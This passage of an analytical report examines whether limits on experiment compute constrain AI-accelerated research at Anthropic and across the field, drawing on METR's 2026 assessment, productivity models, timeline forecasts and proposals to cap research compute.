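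To find out whether near-frontier experiments are the right input, the study would also have to vary the size of the final run. Teams could get the same compute for experiments but prepare recipes for final runs of 10²⁰, 10²¹ or 10²² FLOP. If raw compute is the right input, they should find equally large improvements at every size. If near-frontier experiments are the right input, the improvements should shrink as the final run grows, unless the teams get proportionally more compute. At the rates used earlier, scoring a recipe at 10²² FLOP would cost about $17,000, so fifty runs would cost $850,000, plus the trials. The study would show the pattern only up to 10²² FLOP, and only a leading laboratory could check whether it continues to 10²⁶.

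The laboratories could also check their own records to see how often the winner of a small trial also won a larger one. If small trials have become better predictors over the years, *x* is rising and thinking is already replacing some testing. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Real figures could then replace the third that Whitfill and Wu assumed. Even Anthropic's prospectus does not separate experiments from its other research compute.

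## What has happened as AI does more of the research

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR's staff studied some of the internal research data that Anthropic's prospectus leaves out and interviewed about 15 employees. They wanted to find out whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, and how much of any speed-up came from AI. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

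### Twice the pace

The main public evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic has progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

The estimate depends partly on models that the public can't use. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. The newsletter thezvi argues that progress across the public models alone could still be seen as steady except for a single jump at Claude Mythos, but not once the internal models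 are included.

METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on scaling up compute. Yet its staff are confident that the acceleration did not come from training compute, which was still growing but no faster than before. If compute and better methods had each contributed half of Anthropic's earlier progress, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates for the best models generally, then methods must have improved three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. To get the same result from compute alone, Anthropic would have had to increase its training compute 125-fold a year instead of fivefold.

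Consistent with this account, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. A 10²⁶ FLOP run costs about $170 million at the worked example's rates, or nearly $700 million if it consists of reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilization. A trial a tenth as large would cost $17 million to $70 million. The $5.9 billion that Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 would pay for about 85 to 350 such trials. If McCandlish is right, Anthropic can afford many near-frontier experiments, at least by the standard of its own released models.

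METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though with great uncertainty. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and does not yet make major contributions to model training on its own.

Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement in which McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up. The figure is therefore a judgement by people who saw the data, and they disagreed about how to interpret it.

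### How much faster the researchers work

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because employees answered with little thought and individual speedups do not speed up the whole company equally. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing.

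The amount of code Anthropic produces is firmer evidence. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a METR note from July, Thomas Kwa calculated what this implies for a researcher's total output:

*U* = *M*^β

*M* is the factor by which the amount of code increases, β is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI, and *U* is the factor by which their output increases. If β is one half, *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.8, even if AI helps only with code.

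This formula assumes that code can moderately substitute for other research work. Kwa found that other assumptions give nearly the same answer, because researchers shift their time between coding and other work. If code is a poor substitute, they spend only 17 percent of their time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding 23 times as productive to yield eight times the code. They spend the time saved on other work, and their overall output rises 2.75-fold. If code is a very good substitute, they spend 95 percent of their time coding, each hour of coding is 4.2 times as productive, and overall output rises 3.1-fold.

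The estimate is more sensitive to how useful the extra code is. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become that much wordier, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate for a researcher's output falls to around 2. Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

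More productive researchers don't speed up research by the same factor, because they also need compute. Kwa uses a rule proposed by Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research:

pace = *L*^0.55 × *E*^0.45

As before, *L* is research labour and *E* is experiment compute, each as a multiple of its starting value. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explained that a fourfold increase in labour would mean AI was as useful to Anthropic as having all its technical employees do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. He considered that very unlikely.

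With experiment compute fixed, Kwa's 2.8-fold increase in output would make research 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold increase. The 12-fold increase from the polls would make research 3.9 times as fast, well above METR's estimate. Employees have probably overestimated their productivity, but a compute bottleneck could also explain the gap. If labour and compute are strong complements, with ρ at −1 in the earlier production function, 12 times the labour makes research only about 1.8 times as fast. A true 12-fold gain for researchers and a twofold gain for the company would then suggest a severe bottleneck. The polls are too unreliable to establish this, but better measurements of individual productivity could.

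### How much of the credit belongs to compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but did not publicly rule it out for experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI gave Anthropic a strong reason to buy more experiment compute, because researchers who produce more ideas need more chips to test them.

Under Greenblatt's rule, doubling labour productivity alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.55, or 1.46. Each unit of experiment compute then becomes more valuable, because there are more good ideas to test. If Anthropic can buy compute at a constant price, it should double its compute too, restoring the old ratio of compute to labour. That multiplies the pace by another 2^0.45, or 1.37, so the pace doubles overall.

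On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 percent of this doubling and compute for 45 percent. If METR's 80 percent is split the same way, AI accounts for 44 percent of the acceleration, added compute for 36 percent, and other causes for the original 20 percent. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives these figures and describes Tadepalli's replies to several objections.

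One objection is that compute gets more expensive as a laboratory buys more. The table applies Greenblatt's rule to a laboratory whose researchers become twice as productive and which buys compute until another chip would not be worth its price.

| Rise in the price of compute with each doubling | Increase in experiment compute | Pace of research | AI's share of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 55% |
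| 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 72% |
| 2.5 times | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 81% |
| 4 times | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 85% |
| Compute fixed | none | 1.46 times | 100% |

Tadepalli likewise finds that AI's share reaches 80 percent only if the price rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute. The market of 2026 may have come close to that. Anthropic's quarterly compute spending grew 4.8-fold in a year. If the price it paid rose by 60 percent, as it did for one-year H100 contracts, Anthropic got about three times as much compute, and the price rose about 1.3-fold per doubling. If the price rose by 160 percent, as it did for H200 rentals from January, Anthropic got less than twice as much, and the price rose about 2.9-fold per doubling. Market rents are only a crude guide to what Anthropic paid, since it bought about half its compute on cheaper multiyear deals. But the price that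 matters here is that of the last chips it bought, which were mostly on expensive short-term deals.

Tadepalli also replies that if labour and compute are stronger complements than Greenblatt's rule assumes, a laboratory will pay high prices to avoid running short of either. In that case, AI's share stays below 75 percent even if the price quadruples with each doubling.

Anthropic may also have been unable to move compute into research quickly enough. AI would deserve 80 percent of the credit only if, after a year, the company had made less than a third of the ideal shift. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if leading laboratories did not constantly reconsider how they divide their compute. But Anthropic bought much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, probably before it knew how productive AI would make its researchers.

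Anthropic's accounts allow a rough test. Its spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company's total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023. Only growth above that earlier trend counts toward the acceleration, and spending was only about 25 percent above it. Under Greenblatt's rule, that is enough to make research about 10 percent faster, far short of the doubling in Tadepalli's example.

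The test could mislead in either direction. Anthropic's figure covers more than experiments, and spending on experiments may have grown faster or slower than the total. Rents also rose, so each dollar bought less computation. The accounts stop in June, before Anthropic finished the three models that raised METR's estimate.

The size of the speed-up, however, makes Tadepalli's account more plausible. If methods began improving three times as fast, AI would have had to make researchers 7.4 times as productive with experiment compute fixed, but only three times as productive if compute grew in proportion. The lower figure is close to Kwa's estimate of 2.8. Neither calculation shows how much of the speed-up came from more productive researchers and how much from more compute, but METR may have the data to work that out.

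Another objection is that labour might matter more than an exponent of 0.55 implies. Tadepalli answers that laboratories spend less on staff than on R&D compute, which suggests a lower exponent. With an exponent of one third, the value implied by the spending estimate in the previous section, AI's share of METR's 80 percent falls to 27 points and compute's rises to 53.

Part of the dispute may only be about what "due to AI" means. Without AI, Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the extra compute, so METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole doubling. But if Anthropic had kept its AI and been unable to get the extra compute, the pace would have risen to 1.46 times its earlier level instead of doubling, under Greenblatt's rule. This second comparison is more useful for judging whether the cost of trials holds AI back, and it is also why Tadepalli sees more promise in limits on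 R&D compute.

### Cheap code and the demand for trials

Anthropic researchers describe the change similarly in remarks that Barlark quotes from Tadepalli's post. One says that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another reports being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". These are a few selected comments, but they come from people who run the trials.

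Cheaper coding can increase demand for compute because it lowers the total cost of trying an idea. Suppose a small trial takes $10,000 of staff time and $10,000 of compute. A laboratory has 100 ideas worth testing at $20,000 each, and another 200 worth testing at $11,000 but not at $20,000. If AI cuts the staff cost to $1,000 per trial, all 300 are worth testing. The staff bill falls from $1 million to $300,000, but the compute bill rises from $1 million to $3 million. If the laboratory can't get more chips, it can still run only 100 trials, and the other 200 ideas have to wait.

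After this change, compute makes up 91 percent of the cost of each trial. Even free coding would reduce the cost by only another 9 percent, so further improvements in coding make far fewer additional trials worth running. O'Shei (2026) likewise argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that engineers who write and debug experiments faster still have to wait for time on the cluster, and so increase demand for it.

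AI coding does much less to lower the cost of large, near-frontier trials. If a trial uses $10 million of compute and $100,000 of staff time, cutting the staff cost by 90 percent lowers the total by less than 1 percent. AI coding may also produce more ideas that deserve a large trial. In the earlier funnel, tripling the number of ideas would raise the cost of the first round from $100 million to $300 million. The laboratory would then have three times as many good candidates for the same number of large trials.

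AI can also reduce the compute that each trial needs. An agent that finds a fault in the training software and doubles utilization has in effect doubled the number of chips. METR had data on Anthropic's improvements in utilization and efficiency, but their size isn't public.

Despite the researchers' complaints, METR saw no evidence that a shortage of experiment compute would significantly limit progress over the next 12 months. It reached the same conclusion about training compute, data and algorithms. METR's staff were not confident in this assessment because their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they received more detailed information.

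The complaints and METR's finding are compatible. A researcher can be short of compute every week while the company keeps progressing faster, especially if it can buy much more compute each year. The finding is evidence against an imminent stall at Anthropic, but more chips might still speed up the work.

### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

If better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI, the process might keep accelerating by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (lead author Tom Cunningham of METR) calls acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Anthropic's experience does not meet this definition, because its compute grew rapidly throughout the period.

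The model follows two feedback loops. In the first, existing methods affect how easy it is to find better ones, usually by making it harder. In the second, better methods make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements. Economists measure the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1 percent change in another. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

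*s* + *a* × *c* > 1

Here *s* is the strength of the first loop. In the second loop, *a* measures how much AI's capabilities rise as methods improve, and *c* measures how much the flow of new improvements increases as capabilities rise. If the total equals 1, methods keep improving at a constant percentage rate. If it is below 1, the rate falls.

Experiment compute affects *c*. If it is fixed and a strong complement to capable AI, *c* falls as capabilities grow.

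In an invented example, suppose *s* is 0.5 and *a* × *c* starts at 0.7, for a total of 1.2, so progress accelerates at first. If ρ is −0.5 in the earlier production function and labour and compute start with equal weight, a tenfold increase in AI research labour roughly halves the effect of adding more. The second loop falls to about 0.34 and the total to 0.84, so the acceleration fades. Limited compute can therefore stop an acceleration even if the starting conditions were right, and this might be hard to predict from its early stages.

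Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close the real process is to the threshold, using points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculated that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive to reach it. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that the gain per point has been about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents. At the industry's recent pace of 14 points a year, 9 percent per point compounds to a 3.3-fold rise in research productivity each year, while 15 percent would compound to a sevenfold rise.

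Their estimate implies that AI progress was not yet sustaining itself, but they call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the figure has been rising. They published it in September 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. A doubling of the pace does not refute the estimate, because growing compute and a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can together produce a large acceleration.

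The paper also distinguishes narrow gains, such as doing better on AI research benchmarks, from broad gains in economically useful work. METR's evidence is mostly about tasks with clear success criteria, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks. Choosing which idea deserves a $100 million trial is a messy task, so better scores may be weak evidence that AI can choose well.

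### One company's record

METR compared Anthropic's progress with the company's own earlier progress, and it lists an unusually low growth rate in 2023–2025 as one reason it might be overestimating the acceleration. If Anthropic was catching up with methods that rivals already used, its progress could double without the frontier moving any faster. METR also gives reasons it might be underestimating the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

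The public record for the whole industry does not show a doubling over the same period. In Epoch AI's table, the best score rose 7.4 points in the six months to June 2026, or about 15 points a year, close to the average since September 2024. This is only weak evidence against METR's finding, because the public index excludes unreleased models and Anthropic's gains were largest in models it finished after June.

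Anthropic could also progress faster by taking compute from others. Google and SpaceX rent chips to Anthropic that they could have used for their own trials, so extra experiments at Anthropic may mean fewer elsewhere. Anthropic would then speed up more than the field as a whole. The field could instead speed up more than Anthropic if Anthropic's methods spread and other developers can skip the trials behind them.

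Anthropic's history also doesn't show how much of the speed-up came from AI and how much from compute, because both grew at once. OpenAI would be a useful comparison because, according to You, its compute spending has grown more slowly than Anthropic's, at about threefold a year. If an equally detailed assessment found a similar speed-up at OpenAI with less growth in experiment compute, METR's emphasis on AI would be more convincing. A smaller speed-up would support Tadepalli's view, as long as OpenAI's researchers had gained as much from AI as Anthropic's.

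## How long a delay the cost could cause

A trial that is too expensive today may be affordable in a year or two if laboratories keep adding compute. Suppose a trial needs *X* times as much compute as a laboratory can spare, and the laboratory's budget for trials, counted in FLOP, grows by a factor of *g* each year. The wait in years is

*t* = ln *X* ÷ ln *g*

| Yearly growth in the trial budget | Wait if the trial is 10 times too large | Wait if it is 100 times too large |
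|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 1.4-fold | 6.8 years | 13.7 years |

In the top row, a laboratory's trial budget grows as fast as frontier training compute has grown. The bottom row is close to the growth that better chips alone would provide if the laboratory stopped increasing its spending.

The formula applies when the trial stays the same size. If the trial has to be a fixed share of the frontier, and the frontier grows by a factor of *h* each year, the wait becomes ln *X* ÷ ln(*g*/*h*). If the budget grows fivefold each year and the frontier fourfold, the budget would take about ten years to catch up with a trial that is ten times too large, and if both grow at the same rate, it would never catch up.

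A long wait to test one idea need not delay superhuman AI for long. At Epoch AI's rates, training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods add a sixfold gain, which together make 30-fold progress a year. Missing an idea with a compute multiplier of 10 would set the field back by ln 10 ÷ ln 30 years, or about eight months, however long the idea had to wait. Missing one with a multiplier of 2 would set it back about ten weeks. The delay could be much longer if many good ideas were waiting at once, or if one of them gave models an ability that nothing else could. It would also be longer if other progress were slow, which is likely if compute stops growing quickly.

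### A forecast with slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much such a slowdown would matter. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

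In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by *A*, the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve according to

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

This is Whitfill and Wu's formula from the earlier section, with experiment compute, *E*, as the only input and 1 − β in place of φ. The higher β is, the faster new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives a growth rate proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β. This rate can stay constant only if *A*^β grows as fast as *E*^λ, so in steady growth the logarithm of *A* rises λ/β times as fast as the logarithm of *E*. If λ/β is 0.95, an estimate they cite for OpenAI, and experiment compute grows fivefold a year, algorithms improve 4.6-fold a year.

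Slower growth in compute therefore slows both the growth of final training runs and the improvement of algorithms. If compute for training and experiments grows at half its former rate on a logarithmic scale, the horizon does too, and its doubling time rises from seven months to fourteen.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI, using the company's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information. In those projections, OpenAI's compute follows the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. They assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. Under these assumptions, a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and a one-month horizon at 80 percent reliability arrives seven years late. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown.

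The delays could also be longer. The main forecast assumes that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed instead that this gain shrinks as compute grows, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

They checked the assumption on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Ten times as much compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation, or 95 percent when they also adjusted for how well each model balanced size and data. They do not consider the evidence decisive, and the gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models.

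This check holds the algorithms fixed, so it cannot test the model's most doubtful assumption, that experiment compute alone drives their improvement. That assumption rules out the possibility that AI researchers could keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips, which the elasticity estimates described earlier left open. When Whitfill and colleagues added human labour to the model, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

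AI labour could grow much faster than human staff. If it made total research labour grow tenfold a year, the same formula implies that halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by only 25 to 30 percent. But AI labour also needs chips, so total labour might not grow that quickly if compute growth slowed.

### What has happened to horizons since

Horizons soon began to grow faster than the forecast's starting trend of 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, calculates that horizons had recently doubled about every 3.5 months, or grown tenfold a year. Compute spending had not sped up to match. If horizon growth were always proportional to compute growth, compute would have had to grow about 11-fold a year, up from 3.5-fold.

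The post suggests progress depends less on compute than people had believed, because laboratories can find new methods, such as large-scale reinforcement learning, that improve models without faster growth in total compute. But it predicts that the effect will be temporary. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of training, so laboratories could increase it very quickly for a while. Once it takes up much of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. The post predicted slower progress in 2026 or 2027, but Epoch AI's broader index had shown no slowdown by June 2026.

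These measurements don't test what happens when compute growth slows, because in the forecast the slowdown begins only around 2028, but they do affect which milestones it would delay. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of 14 hours at 50 percent reliability and one hour at 80 percent. METR now puts the 50 percent horizon at about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, 14 times as long. If horizons grew tenfold a year, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability by spring 2027, and even at the old seven-month doubling time they would reach it by spring 2028. Most of the predicted four-year delay would then disappear, because models would reach the milestone before compute growth slowed much.

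The 80 percent horizon starts lower, at one hour. It would reach a month in spring 2028 at the faster pace, or in mid-2030, well into the projected slowdown, at the slower one. It may be hard to tell when models pass either milestone, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

### Timeline models that include AI researchers

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI does more and more of the research. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments a laboratory can complete, while "research taste", or skill in choosing experiments and interpreting their results, determines how much it learns from each. As AI automates coding, further gains in coding matter less because experiment compute becomes the limit. Better taste can still speed up progress by making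 each experiment more valuable.

In the model, labour and experiment compute are slight complements (ρ is about −0.15), so the gains from adding labour alone have a high limit.

The group's central forecast for an AI that could outperform a leading company's coders moved back five years, from January 2027 to December 2031. About one year of that shift came from adding experiment compute as an input to software progress, where the group's previous model had counted only labour. Projecting slower growth in compute and staff added about another year. Assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could outperform those coders added about two more.

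AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has since moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's forecasts slightly more. The August version also simulates the training run needed to turn better methods into a better model, which makes the fastest accelerations less likely. But it still uses compute projections from December 2025, and one of its authors now expects more investment than those projections assume. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

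Slower compute growth affects the late end of the range most. The AI Futures Project explains that if automation has not arrived within a few years, the remaining progress must happen while compute and staff grow more slowly, which spreads out the possible dates.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reaches a similar result with a more explicit slowdown. It assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then about twofold, with growth gradually falling to 1.25-fold by 2058. It also makes several cautious assumptions, including that AI never fully automates research. Its median date for automating 99 percent of AI R&D is still 2032.

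Compute has most of the weight in this model, since labour accounts for only 12 to 35 percent of the combined returns. Automation continues despite the slowdown because AI keeps taking over tasks, which lets people concentrate on the rest. If AI does 90 percent of the tasks, for example, people can put ten times as much effort into each remaining one. Kwa, who built the model, thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In his model, they arrive later only if returns to software research diminish rapidly and automation also improves slowly. He spent about 15 hours on the model and describes its inputs as educated guesses, so the exact date deserves little weight.

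### Why a compute slowdown could mean long timelines

People who think compute is the main driver of progress often expect superhuman AI either fairly soon or much later. As *METR Time Horizons* describes the argument, companies might reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly everything people can) while they are rapidly buying more chips. Continuing that expansion after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, so if they have not succeeded by then, they may face many years of smaller gains from better chips and algorithms.

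The length of the delay depends on whether algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does. Suppose superhuman AI requires a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The table starts from fivefold growth in compute and sixfold gains in algorithmic efficiency.

| Yearly growth in compute | Years needed if algorithms slow in proportion | Years needed if algorithms keep improving 6-fold |
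|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2-fold | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| 1.4-fold | 9.7 | 3.2 |

Cutting compute growth from fivefold to 1.4-fold delays superhuman AI by almost eight years in the middle column and by just over one year in the last. The thousandfold requirement is invented, but the gap between the columns would be proportionally the same for any requirement. An estimated 88 percent of past algorithmic gains depended on scale and would shrink if runs stopped growing, which supports the middle column. Horizons have grown faster without faster growth in compute, which supports the last column. The true delay is probably between the two, and AI researchers could bring it closer to the last column.

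Models centred on compute do not always predict long timelines. The AI Futures Project reports that one such model of automation, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), predicts artificial general intelligence in 2034 with its median settings.

### Money, chips and power

Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can probably continue until 2030. According to the report, the most credible reasons for a departure from this trend are changes in how society coordinates AI development, including changes in investor sentiment. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten people with strong general forecasting records. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to start growing much faster. METR called the pace of investment already needed to sustain progress "potentially unsustainable".

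Money could become a limit. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. If that tripled each year, it would pass $1 trillion in 2029 and $4 trillion in 2030. Revenue might grow enough to pay for this, but its growth has to slow at some point, and growth in compute spending probably will too. The AI Futures Project put the leading AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion in late 2025, growing roughly fourfold a year, and calculated that if nothing slowed it, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the whole world economy, by the end of 2031.

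Companies also have to turn the money into working chips. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion, so a trillion dollars would build about 26 sites, each using about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. Chip factories and power supplies take years to expand, so a company with enough money might still have to wait. Whitfill and colleagues cite an argument that lengthening lead times will slow compute growth.

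Scarcity could also make trials more expensive even while the total supply of compute is growing. Todd argues that if AI could do the work of a remote employee, the price of compute might rise towards the value of that work. He estimates that one H100 can run about ten GPT-5-level AI workers. A typical American office worker costs about $50 an hour. If an H100 rented for even the cost of one such worker, the earlier billion-dollar trial would cost $20 billion. A laboratory that owned its chips would not pay that rent, but it would give up $20 billion worth of other work. High prices might not last, because they would attract investment in new data centers.

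### Deliberate limits on research compute

Governments could also slow progress on purpose. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The AI Futures Project had already proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

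*How to pace the US frontier*, a later proposal from AI Futures Project, would limit research compute directly. It suggests requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results and code they publish. This would leave only 5 percent for making models more capable, including experiments, training and running AI researchers. The group assumes the safety research would also improve capabilities, by as much as another 5 percent of compute would.

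*Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in research compute would make a rapid acceleration driven by AI researchers about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. Reducing the share of compute that Anthropic uses for research from two-thirds in early 2026 to an effective 10 percent would be a 6.6-fold cut. If the slowdown follows a power law in the size of the cut, progress would be about four times slower.

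Under Greenblatt's rule, a tenfold cut in experiment compute would make research only 2.8 times slower. That calculation assumes the amount of labour stays the same, but once AI does the research, a company with fewer chips can run fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments.

A fixed percentage becomes less restrictive as total compute grows. If a company's compute tripled each year, its research compute would return to its original level after 1.7 years, by the same formula as for a trial too large to run now. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a constant share would cause most of the delay at lower levels of capability, whereas it wants most of the delay when AI is close to superintelligence. It therefore proposes that regulators adjust the percentages as they measure the models' capabilities.

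felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, instead proposes a hard cap on total R&D compute and a tax that rises as a company approaches it. A limit on the size of individual training runs would serve only as a backstop, because companies could keep improving their algorithms with the rest of their R&D compute. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, similarly combines a ban on large training runs with restrictions on research.

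The main objection is that researchers could get around a cap with small trials and better methods. Each of the 36 innovations Barnett studied took less than $1.7 million of compute. Five percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 was about $450 million, enough for some 260 experiments of that size. The same allowance would not pay for a single $1 billion trial, and it would also have to cover training the next model. A cap would therefore restrict tests near the frontier much more than the search for ideas that work at small scale. It might also encourage researchers to look for methods that need little compute, which would be harder to regulate.

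Companies could also try to evade the rules. The AI Futures Project warns that a company could have an outside customer generate training data and sell it back, so that the work would count as customer use. It proposes banning such purchases, forbidding training on customers' data and giving auditors extensive access to the companies.

A temporary cap might delay superhuman AI by less than the length of the cap. felipecalerof points out that chips and algorithms would keep improving during the cap, so companies could make unusually fast progress once it ended. A long cap would be harder to enforce, because reaching the forbidden level would get cheaper, so more organisations could afford it. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* warns that a slowdown could postpone economic benefits, and that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many policies.

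Nobody has tried such a cap on a leading laboratory, but the American limit on Chinese companies' use of overseas clusters may provide some evidence. If Chinese laboratories keep finding good methods but take longer to release new flagship models, that would suggest a cap delays large runs more than it delays discovery.
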